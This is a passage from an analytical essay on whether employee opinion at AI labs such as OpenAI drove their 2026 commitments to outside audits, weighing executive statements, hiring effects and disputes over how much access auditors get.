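Staff opinion can match a lab's decision without having caused it. OpenAI says it uses outside testers to guard against "self-confirmation", the risk that a company sees what it hopes to see in its own results. A manager could reach that view without prompting from staff. The reason is sensible enough that many managers probably believe it, although companies may publish flattering reasons for what they do.

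Lab leaders and staff also agreed on much about AI's pace in 2026. The day after staff published their statement, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki had also signed the staff statement, so it makes little sense to describe either side as pressuring the other.

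Executives can also influence staff opinion, since they decide whom to hire and which risks the company talks about. People who distrust a lab's approach to safety may never apply there. High support for audits among a lab's employees could therefore be a result of its policy rather than a cause.

People who support outside audits in general can still disagree about the details. Managers and staff at OpenAI both said they wanted outside evaluators, but they disagreed about how to handle information, and the researchers worried about how much access evaluators would have in future. Managers are responsible for trade secrets and the company's legal position, so they have more reason than safety researchers to limit what auditors see. If staff opinion does put pressure on labs, it will probably do so in disputes like these, not in the decision to hire an auditor.

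The most likely explanation for the change since 2023 is that labs began using outside testers partly because managers and safety staff both saw some value in it, then promised much more in 2026 because of the break-ins and the government's response. Staff support probably made those promises easier to make, and employees such as Korbak helped investigators. But no public case resembles Maven, in that no lab is publicly known to have resisted an outside audit until pressure from employees made managers back down.

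The auditors due by 31 December could provide evidence that staff opinion affects labs' decisions about outside audits. For example, if a lab refused to let its auditor see records from before an incident, then reversed that decision after its engineers threatened to leave, that would be strong evidence that staff pressure had influenced the lab.
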